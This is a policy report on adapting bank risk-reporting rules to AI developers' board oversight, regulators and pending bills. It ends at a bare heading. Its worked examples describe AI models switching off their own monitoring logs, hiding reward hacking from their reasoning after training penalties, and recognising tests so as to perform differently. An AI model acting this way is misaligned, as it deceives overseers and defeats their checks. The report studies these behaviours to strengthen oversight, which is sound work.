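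The public facts do not settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can believe he has removed everything sensitive while his employer disagrees about what is sensitive. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules said about it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by others.

Companies have good reasons to control such exchanges, because an evaluator's files could reveal how to build a dangerous model or get around its safeguards. Anthropic also binds its outside reviewers to confidentiality, but its policy specifies what they will receive and leaves them otherwise free to publish their concerns. OpenAI's two published frameworks describe when it may use outside evaluators, but not what staff may tell them. Without a clear rule, researchers have to guess what they may say, and those who fear for their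 jobs will probably say less.

California's SB 53 protects covered employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR, even when the company has hired them. It is also unclear whether anything the three passed on was a warning about a serious danger.

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and made it public. They warned that internal and external messages about their dismissal had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also highlights this possible effect. So far the evidence for it is the judgement of three people who lost their jobs. An anonymous survey of the remaining staff would be better evidence, and the EU's code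 lists such surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may conclude that speaking frankly with an evaluator is dangerous. The company's board would then lose information without anyone deciding to withhold it. To check for this, directors could ask how many concerns staff raised before and after October, and could speak to METR without managers present. A fall in the number could mean either that there are fewer problems or that fewer people are reporting them.

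### How outsiders compare the developers

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A panel of experts grades each company using public documents and its answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. These grades cover much more than internal reporting, so they are weak evidence of what a director learns before a release.

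The July 2025 edition of the index found that OpenAI was the only company it covered that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published its own policy on reporting breaches and protecting the people who report them. Anthropic says the March 2026 update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something is a breach. The index may have encouraged this, although California's law had also come into force by then.

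*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, judges that the update improved the framework overall but calls the new governance section thin. It also finds that the company still relies on its own judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders. According to GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's policy, the new reports let the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Directors would then at least have that warning in writing.

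All these assessments rest mainly on what companies publish. A developer that publishes detailed rules and ignores them could score better than one that briefs its directors every week and publishes nothing. The bank supervisors who graded compliance with the Principles could examine internal records. Anthropic's yearly outside review comes closer to such an inspection, but the company's policy does not commit it to publishing the result.

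## What the principles would ask of an AI developer

AI developers already write reports on safety findings. The Principles would mostly change the records staff keep for those reports, the figures the reports must include, and who checks them. Several researchers have proposed borrowing from bank risk management for AI, though none of them started from BCBS 239.

### Who has proposed borrowing from banks

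In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposes making research and product managers the first line of defence, risk and legal staff the second, and internal audit the third. He argues that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. Large technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, while research labs usually had no internal auditors. He concludes that the large companies needed to extend internal audit to AI and the labs needed to set up internal audit.

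Schuett acknowledges that little evidence supports the model. In a 2015 survey, three-quarters of internal auditors said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though this measures perception rather than risk itself. Critics say the second line is too close to the people who make the profits and sees only what they choose to show it, a problem Credit Suisse's risk department had with Archegos.

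*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws more on other industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Its scheme has a stated level of acceptable risk, measurable warning signs with thresholds set in advance, a risk register, a chief risk officer, a board committee and audit. The paper also warns that managers at every level have reasons to pass good news upwards, so leaders may receive only a small part of the bad news.

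Several of the same researchers then scored 12 AI companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). One criterion, on reporting risk to senior managers and the board, is the closest that work on AI has come to the Principles. On that criterion, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 75%, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%, and xAI and Cohere scored zero. The scores cover only written commitments, and some of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

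Other work covers related questions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) covers reports that developers send to outsiders. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) extends American rules for banks' models to generative AI, but those rules bind the bank that uses a model, not the company that trained it.

Nobody seems to have proposed applying BCBS 239 itself to AI developers. The application below is this report's own, and no regulator, company or researcher has endorsed it.

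### The translation, principle by principle

The 11 principles for banks would translate like this:

| Group | Principle | What the developer would keep or produce | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2. Data architecture | An inventory of models, a dictionary of test terms, and lineage from test logs to board papers | Well |
| | 3. Accuracy and integrity | Logs that the tested model cannot alter, and repeat runs of some tests | Partly, because there are no accounts to compare with |
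| | 4. Completeness | Findings on every model, including internal ones | Well for models, badly for dangers that nobody has thought of |
| | 5. Timeliness | Test results within days, and within hours if a model escapes its test environment | Well |
| | 6. Adaptability | Full transcripts of tests, so that staff can put new questions to old runs | Well |
| Report | 7. Accuracy | Results with their margin of error and the effort that testers made | Partly, because more effort can change the result |
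| | 8. Comprehensiveness | Findings set against limits, with forecasts and recommendations | Partly, because few limits are measurable |
| | 9. Clarity and usefulness | An explanation of what each result means for the decision at hand | Well |
| | 10. Frequency | A regular report, plus one for each significant change to a model | Well, if changes trigger reports |
| | 11. Distribution | Conclusions for everyone who must act, and dangerous details for very few | Well, with stricter secrecy |
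| Accountability | 1. Governance | Rules approved by the board, a named executive, a register of open problems, and independent validation | Well, apart from a shortage of qualified people |

The scores by Stelling and colleagues fit this pattern. A company that matched the best score any company earned on each criterion would reach 75% on governance, where the median company scored 20%, but only 39% on analysing risk. These results suggest that good governance practices exist and companies have not adopted them, whereas good methods for measuring the risk may not exist yet. An AI developer could therefore copy a bank's register next month, but not its way of setting limits.

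### What the developer would keep

Under the principles, an AI developer would keep a dictionary of test terms that defines "success rate", what counts as an attempt, and which version of the model a result describes. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of its attempts. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or 35%, so an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Without shared definitions, one team could report 10% and another 65%, and both would be right.

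One company can agree on such terms with little effort. Agreement between companies is a long way off, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that their frameworks define risk tiers and thresholds differently. Directors don't need companies to agree, because they oversee only one.

An inventory of models would list every model that the company has released, uses internally or is still training, with the tools each one can use and the date of its last tests. It would include internal models because, as Campos and colleagues point out, an AI model can cause harm during training, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts flying. Variants make the inventory harder to keep, because if staff adapt one model for 30 internal uses, the original's test results may not apply to all 30, just as a risk total for the parent bank does not describe each subsidiary.

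**Lineage from the log to the board paper.** Consider again the invented model that switched off the log of its own actions in 4 of 500 runs. The finding might reach the board like this:

1. A recorder outside the test environment stores everything the model does in the 500 runs.
2. A grading program, often another AI model, marks the runs in which the model switched off its own log. It marks four.
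3. A script divides 4 by 500 and gets 0.8%.
4. A tester writes in the technical report that the model switched off its log in 0.8% of runs.
5. An executive's assistant writes in the board paper that the model "rarely" interferes with monitoring.

Each step can go wrong. For example, if the script in step 3 discards runs with incomplete logs as technical failures, it will drop the four runs that matter and report 0 of 496. Someone who compares the 500 runs started with the 496 reported will notice the gap, much as staff at Veldmark's bank could notice a missing feed from Frankfurt.

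The word "rarely" in step 5 is the other weak point. At the measured rate of 4 in 500, or 0.8%, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would switch off its log 8,000 times a day. That result is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. With lineage, a director who doubts "rarely" can ask for the figure, the number of runs and the four transcripts. The company could also require the tester in step 4 to approve the sentence in step 5, which would take a few minutes.

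Lineage is probably easier for an AI developer than for a bank. The developer's test records are recent and already digital, while a bank may have to decipher the program code of another bank it bought 20 years ago. However, the developer has to prevent the model from accessing the system that records the tests.

### Two ways to report one training run

A real case shows what the materiality test would change. AI models learn partly from rewards, and they sometimes earn a reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, so staff can often read about the shortcuts a model is taking. If training punishes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

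Google saw this happen, as Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main ones:

| Measure | Change during training |
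|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

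A manager could give the board only the first figure:

> A training penalty reduced the model's references to cheating by 61%.

The sentence is true, and a director who read it would probably want the same penalty for the next product. Under the materiality test, the entry would have to look more like this:

> In a small experimental run, a training penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. References to cheating fell by 61%, but signs of actual cheating rose by 26%. The model now hides 36.4% of its shortcuts, up from 11.2%, and staff who rely on reading its reasoning would miss them. We recommend not applying such penalties to any model's reasoning, and will report by the end of the month whether any current product was affected.

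The recommendation and deadline are invented, but the figures are Google's. The omitted figures are material because they reverse the decision. They should be included even though the run was small, because using the same penalty to train a product could leave the company unable to monitor that product.

The 61% counts terms, so it does not mean that the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 888 of them. If the number mentioned had fallen by 61%, it would have been 346 at the end. Those 346 would be 63.6% of all shortcuts, making the total 544. Cheating would then have fallen by almost half, but the signs of it rose by 26%.

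The figures fit together better if the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of cheating:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On that assumption, the shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while those it didn't mention quadrupled. Most of the 61% would come from the model using fewer telltale words in each case.

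### Limits that the board sets beforehand

Even the longer entry lacks a limit set in advance, which a bank's report would have. Directors cannot tell whether 36.4% is too high unless the company has already decided how much hidden cheating it will accept.

Campos and colleagues propose pairing each threshold for a sign of danger with a second threshold for the safeguard that the company must have in place once a model reaches the first. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of protection against theft. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500m in economic damage below 1%. They concede that it is hard to connect a test score with a probability of damage using current methods.

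The timing of a limit matters as much as its level, because managers who have already seen a model's results can choose a limit that the model stays within. Credit Suisse did something similar when it raised the limits that Archegos had already broken.

Once there is a limit, testers can also work out how many runs they need. Suppose the board decides that a model may switch off its log in at most one run in 1,000. The invented model did so in 4 of 500 runs, eight times that rate. But 500 runs are too few to show that a model is within the limit, because even if it had never switched off its log, the true rate could have been as high as 0.6%. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a single case to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

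AI developers are weakest at defining how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on this because they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition.

There is also a dispute about who should set the limits. Under the Principles, a bank's board sets its own risk appetite, and the bank's shareholders take the first losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes bank-style control of models as useful wherever an institution delegates decisions to models and must bear their errors itself. An AI developer would bear only part of the harm if its model helped someone build a weapon. Campos and colleagues therefore think that regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through democratic processes, as American aviation rules do when they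 allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is a good reason not to leave the limits to boards permanently, but boards should still set them in the meantime, because a written limit at least gives directors something to hold managers to.

### Who answers for an open problem

The risk register that Campos and colleagues propose would list each risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, its warning signs, the state of the safeguards, and a plan with deadlines. An AI developer should add two fields from the ECB's register for faulty data, which record the root cause and the date of the actual repair, with evidence.

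The root cause will often be the hardest field to fill in. Veldmark's bank could trace its fault to one system in Frankfurt, but an AI developer may never learn why its model switched off a log, because nobody designed that behaviour. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that training produces a model's internal logic, so its developers have no complete blueprint. They may have to list the cause as "unknown" for months, and directors should be able to see how many entries are listed that way.

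An unknown cause also makes it harder to tell whether the problem has been fixed. If staff train the model until it passes the same 500 runs, it may have stopped switching off its log, or it may have learned to switch it off only in situations the test doesn't cover. Google's training run shows that the second outcome is a realistic worry. The people who close the entry should therefore use tests that the training team has never seen.

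The developer's validation team would rerun a sample of tests, trace a few sentences in the board paper back to the transcripts, and check that each limit was set before the result it applies to. This work needs no new science, yet Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they assessed had an established central function to coordinate risk management. Seven, including OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for involving internal audit. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its safety policy, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that person makes risk decisions or challenges them. Campos and colleagues want the chief risk officer to challenge risk decisions, not make them.

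Finding validators is the main obstacle. People who can judge a test for dangerous abilities often work on the team that wrote it, and in 2022 Schuett described the AI auditing profession as still in its infancy. Outside evaluators could do some of this work if companies let them report freely, but all 12 frameworks scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

### Where safety findings differ from bank data

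**AI risk measures have no common unit.** Veldmark's bank could add EUR 320m, EUR 180m and EUR 140m, but nobody can add a 60% score on hacking tasks to four missing logs. Touzet and colleagues make the related criticism that the industry's tests produce ability scores, which are an input to a risk estimate but do not measure harm or its likelihood.

But the Basel Committee does not require a common measure either, and bank directors read about fraud, liquidity and bad loans without adding them up. An AI developer would still gain from putting its findings on one page. Suppose one team finds that a model is good at breaking into computers and another finds that it sometimes switches off its log. Each result may be tolerable alone, but together they describe a model that could break in somewhere and leave no record. Like the three offices that lent to Veldmark, neither team can see the whole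 risk by itself. The bank only had to add up its loans, whereas the developer has to judge how its findings combine. The principles can therefore help a developer gather its findings, but they do not produce a single figure for risk.

**AI developers have no equivalent accounts to reconcile with.** Bank staff can compare risk data with accounts that other people prepared for another purpose. The nearest thing at an AI developer is its record of computer use, because every model runs on chips that somebody pays for. If the chips ran for 10 million hours last month and the models in the inventory account for 9.3 million, staff have to explain the other 700,000, some of which may belong to an unlisted model. This check cannot find a wrong test result, so a second team has to repeat the test, and it may miss the same problems as the first.

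**Results depend on how hard testers tried.** A report that a model failed a task may mean that two experts tried for 40 hours or that one junior employee tried for an afternoon. Bank stress tests have a milder version of this problem, because their results depend on the scenario. The developer can report the hours, the number of attempts and the tools next to each result. It can also set its thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, much as a bank adds a margin where its data are weak. Companies differ widely in how seriously they take this. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining its methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and gave five companies zero. Reporting the effort lets directors discount a weak test, but it cannot show them what a more determined attacker would have achieved.

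**A model may recognise a test.** This is the most serious difference, because a model, unlike a loan, might behave better during an inspection. Google's safety report has a section on whether its model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed in them. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

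The best reply is that banks also deal with parties who deceive them, as Archegos probably did, and that they check such a client's statements against other evidence. A developer can start by separating the runs in which the model writes that it is probably being tested. Suppose it does so in 300 of the 500 runs and never switches off its log in those. All four cases then fall in the other 200 runs, a rate of 2%, and the 0.8% in the board paper is far too reassuring. The developer can also compare tests with records of real use. But a model can notice a test without writing so, and Google's experience shows that the absence of such a remark in its reasoning proves little. A reporting rule can oblige managers to tell directors about this doubt, but it cannot resolve it.

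**AI developers have only a short record of incidents to learn from.** Banks can use decades of data to estimate how often borrowers default. Stelling and colleagues note that some of the possible harms from AI are irreversible, so companies cannot count on learning from accidents as other industries did. To make up for the missing data, Touzet and colleagues propose step-by-step scenarios of how harm could occur. Experts would estimate the probability of each step and revise it after every incident.

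This difference weakens the limits more than the reports. Directors can learn that a model hides a third of its shortcuts without a history of disasters to draw on. The company can also calibrate its forecasters on frequent events, such as training runs. They could predict each new model's test scores before training, and the next board paper could show the predictions beside the results. This would show whether the company tends to underestimate its models, but not whether it underestimates the damage they could do.

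**Models change too fast for monthly reports.** *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that the rules for banks' own models largely assume that a validated model stays stable between reviews. If a developer updates its model every 10 working days and takes 20 to write a report, the report will be two versions out of date when it is finished.

Principle 10 ties the frequency of reports to how fast the risk can change. For an AI developer, each finding could be labeled with the model version it applies to and expire when the company retrains the model or gives it new tools. Two frameworks in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues had similar triggers. Anthropic's specified new tests after a set time or a set increase in computing power, and the Korean company Naver's specified them every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance.

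The company would then have to decide which updates are too small to matter. It would face the same difficulty as a bank that sets a materiality threshold in euros, since a minor update that gives a model internet access may matter more than a major one that improves its French.

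## Whether a regulator could enforce such a rule

An AI developer could adopt all of the translated principles this year and drop them as soon as a rival released a better model. A bank cannot do that, because national law lets its supervisor demand the fault register, question the directors and restrict the business. A reporting rule would bind AI developers only if a public authority had similar powers over them. The authority would need a right to see internal reports, staff who can assess them, examiners inside the company, and penalties it can increase in steps.

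### What each authority can do now

The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. California and New York have their own laws. Governments also test models through institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

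| | Bank supervisors | EU AI Office | California and New York | AI security institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to see internal reports | Standing access to relevant documents | Can demand information it needs to check compliance | Receive the reports that the laws specify | See what a company agrees to share |
| Examiners inside the company | Inspections, and resident examiners at the largest American banks | No provision for resident staff | No provision for resident staff | Only by agreement |
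| Staff able to judge the reports | Specialist inspectors | Own staff and outside experts it appoints | New York is setting up an office | Specialist testers |
| Penalties | From letters to the removal of directors | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15m, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1m per violation, or $3m for repeat violations in New York | None |

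The EU's powers over AI developers come closest to those of bank supervisors. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine a developer for misleading answers. If the documents don't settle the question, it can test the model. But it has to say what it wants and why, whereas a bank examiner can read through the register and find a fault that nobody mentioned. The EU's code of practice also doesn't specify what directors must receive, so a developer could truthfully reply that no board paper on a given finding exists.

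Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework. If the framework promises directors a report before each release, skipping the report breaks the law. A developer that makes no such promise can't be penalized for breaking it, so the act gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The penalty is also small. A fine of $1m is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500m a year, and 0.005% for one with $20bn.

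New York placed its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so its staff will know what a fault register is for. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish such frameworks. Apart from provisions like California's quarterly update on staff complaints, lawmakers have paid less attention to what directors read than to what companies publish.

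Testers at the AI security institutes could tell whether 500 test runs were enough to support a conclusion, but a developer can decline to show them the board paper that relied on those runs.

### How many people it would take

A regulator with strong powers but too few staff would have to rely on what developers told it about most things. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, points out that a requirement to pass an assessment before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with releases. It also notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

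Checking reports takes fewer people than testing models. Suppose five developers each release a model every month, and each assessment takes eight people three weeks. The 60 assessments would take 1,440 person-weeks a year, or about 33 full-time staff. If the regulator instead ran a reporting drill at each developer every quarter, and each drill took four person-weeks, it would need 80 person-weeks a year, or about two staff. These figures are invented, but even if the drills took five times as much work, they would need less than a third as many staff as the assessments. The examiners would need enough skill to recognise when a missing result would have changed the directors' decision.

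Examiners who work inside the company would learn things that a quarterly drill misses, such as which team nobody listens to. But their presence achieves little if they don't require changes. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners noticed its interest rate problems three years in a row but only gave advice.

### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

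| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |
| Who checks the models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
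| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating an equivalent of resident bank examiners. Its evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. They could then compare their results with what directors had read, provided the law also let them see the board papers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs's office also promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills.

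In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that one of the most promising ideas was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. His bill, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, relies on outside verifiers and adds a licence for each advanced model. A licence gives the regulator great leverage before release, when it can ask for any document it likes, but less over a model that staff already use inside the company.

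The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on access, at least in the version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The bill has since been revised, and some details may have changed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records "at any time". The verifier would assess the developer's governance and safeguards, so it could check whether warnings reach the board. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

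This is close to a bank supervisor's standing access, except that the access belongs to a private firm the developer pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The issue is urgent because private auditing is spreading. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

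The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would address part of this problem. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. A verifier that saw a model switch off its own log in 4 of 500 runs would therefore have an incentive to report it that few people in a company have.

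The bill's summary lists reports to the Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general, Congress and the public, but none to the developer's own board. Officials could therefore hear a verifier's warning before the directors did, as could happen with California's reports on internal use. Congress could fix this with one clause requiring a developer to send its directors everything it sends the government, at the same time or earlier.

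How much gets reported depends on how a rule defines an incident. A federal draft from June did not count a model's attempts to deceive its developer as a critical safety incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out. The July bill counts deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The invented model switched off its log while repairing a program, so the exception for designed tests probably wouldn't apply. But a manager could still decide that the risk had not risen materially and report nothing. Under a board-reporting rule, directors would see the finding and the manager's reason for thinking it unimportant.

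Enforcement would also need a working agency. The LessWrong forum essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July version of the bill does little to set one up. The bill gave the new Under Secretary 180 days to write rules for frameworks, for licensing verifiers, and for deciding which changes to a model or framework are significant.

### What could replace a capital add-on

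A supervisor can adjust the size of a capital add-on, which costs the bank money every day until the supervisor is satisfied. AI developers have no capital requirement that a regulator could raise. Making them hold more capital against their own losses would also do little for the people their models harmed.

Limits on release or internal use come closest. A regulator could let a developer with a poor register serve only existing customers, or keep its newest model off the internet until validators had closed the overdue entries. Limits on internal use could hurt a developer even more, because it relies on its models to build the next ones. The proposals in Congress contain cruder versions of these limits. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A late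 board report would not meet that test. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

A regulator could also require a wider safety margin where the evidence is weak, as the ECB does with banks' data. If the limit is again one switched-off log in 1,000 runs, the regulator could assume the worst rate that the tests don't rule out and tie permission to it:

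| Test runs with no failure | Worst rate still plausible (95% confidence) | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | Use the model internally, with a person approving each action |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Use the model internally without approvals |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Release the model |

These permissions are hypothetical. The advantage of the scheme is that the developer can lift the restriction itself by running more tests, just as Veldmark's bank could drop its margin once it knew who its clients were. The limit also applies automatically, without the regulator having to prove wrongdoing, which matters because bank supervisors rarely used the strong measures available to them. The scheme fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, since another 2,500 clean runs would not show how it behaves outside tests.

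Fines work only if they exceed what the developer gains by ignoring the rule. If a new model would bring in $5m a day and properly validating the board's report would delay its release by 30 days, waiting would cost the developer $150m. The July FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1m per violation per day for breaches of its reporting duties, so a developer that released the model at once and validated the report afterwards would pay at most $30m for one violation, saving at least $120m. The bill's fine for defying an emergency order was up to $10m a day, or $300m over the same period, which would make waiting cheaper. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover, or $600m on sales of $20bn, but the Commission would have to justify the amount.

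Personal accountability is easier to apply. A named executive could sign a statement to the regulator that the board had received every finding that could change its decision, much as a member of a bank's management body signs the answers to some of the ECB's questions. But neither the AI Act nor SB 53 gives a regulator the power to remove an AI developer's directors, and the July FRONTIER Act limited criminal penalties to wilful breaches of emergency orders.

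### What speaks for a binding rule

A regulator enforcing a reporting rule would not have to decide how much danger is too much. The July FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody can reliably measure the benefits or the risk. Under a reporting rule, an examiner could check in an afternoon whether directors saw the figure of 4 in 500 and the testers' reservations before the release.

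Directors could still read an excellent report and release the model anyway, so keeping certain models off the market requires a rule about the models themselves. The reporting rule adds a record of who knew what when they decided. A court or regulator can use that record, and Congress could set thresholds later without rebuilding the reports.

A regulator can test whether a company complies by running a fire drill. At 9 am on a Monday, it might ask for every case in the past 90 days in which any model, including internal ones, interfered with its own monitoring, with the number of runs behind each. The company would have until 5 pm on Tuesday to send the list and the last paper its directors received on the subject. If the list contains 4 runs in 500 and the paper contains only the word "rarely", the regulator will know that the directors weren't given the figures.

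A well-organised company could pass that drill and still be hiding something, because the drill tests speed and consistency and the company chooses what goes on the list. The regulator can avoid this problem by starting from a finding it already has. Suppose a security institute discovers a fault in a model and tells the developer's testers on 1 March. On 1 April the regulator asks the directors what they know about it. If they have heard nothing, the reporting route is broken, regardless of the company's written policy. This test wouldn't cover findings that only the company has, but if an outsider's warning doesn't reach the directors, some internal warnings probably don't either.

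### What speaks against it

The rule could produce little more than paperwork. Experience with the bank rules has shown that a firm can have a data policy while nobody is responsible for its client data. Drills and unannounced checks of the register make this harder, since an examiner can ask to see the entries the policy requires, but a developer could still record minor faults carefully and discuss the serious ones by phone. Interviewing testers is the best way to detect this, and the regulator would need the right to do so without managers present.

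Enforcing such a rule could take years. The banks' record is discouraging, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, by which time each developer might have replaced its models several times. AI developers don't have the banks' old systems, but banks were also slow to do simple things such as naming a data owner. A law could start with the simple steps, requiring a board report before each major release starting within 90 days of passing, and leave inventories and independent validation for later. The SAFE AI Act already staggers its measures in this way, with emergency orders available almost at once.

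Smaller firms would bear a heavier burden. Ten people at $400,000 each would cost $4m a year, which is a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $20m a year. The July FRONTIER Act avoided this by setting size thresholds, as part of what Obernolte's office announced as a "risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Developers with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI development spending over three years had to have a framework and an annual audit. For the smallest of them, $4m a year is about 1.2% of that spending. Only developers with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of spending had to hire a verifier, and for them the same sum is at most 0.12%.

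The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of computing power, and let the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. Better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger better, but someone would have to test small firms' models to apply it.

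The hardest objection to answer is that staff might stop writing things down. If the regulator can read the register, a tester may describe four hidden logs as "a logging issue", or mention them only in conversation. The directors would then know less than they would have without the rule. Staff may also fear lawsuits, because people who sue a company in American courts can usually obtain its relevant internal documents, even if the regulator keeps the register confidential.

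The kind of liability affects whether a developer benefits from keeping warnings out of writing. If victims have to prove that the developer was careless, a written warning that managers ignored is their best evidence, so the developer is better off without one. If the developer is liable whatever it knew, it gains much less from avoiding written warnings, and a warning might help staff prevent the harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could weaken the incentive to avoid written warnings if the final wording doesn't make liability depend on what the company knew. The Institute for Security and Technology also says liability for severe harms is what would give the other duties consequences, but it finds that the blueprint it reviewed had not turned this principle into a workable standard.

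Regulators could also reward candour directly by extending the July bill's treatment of verifiers to a developer's own staff. Someone who recorded a fault and proposed a repair would be protected, while someone who knew of the fault and left no record would not. Testers would not believe this promise until the regulator had kept it in at least one embarrassing case.

### Protected reporting in aviation

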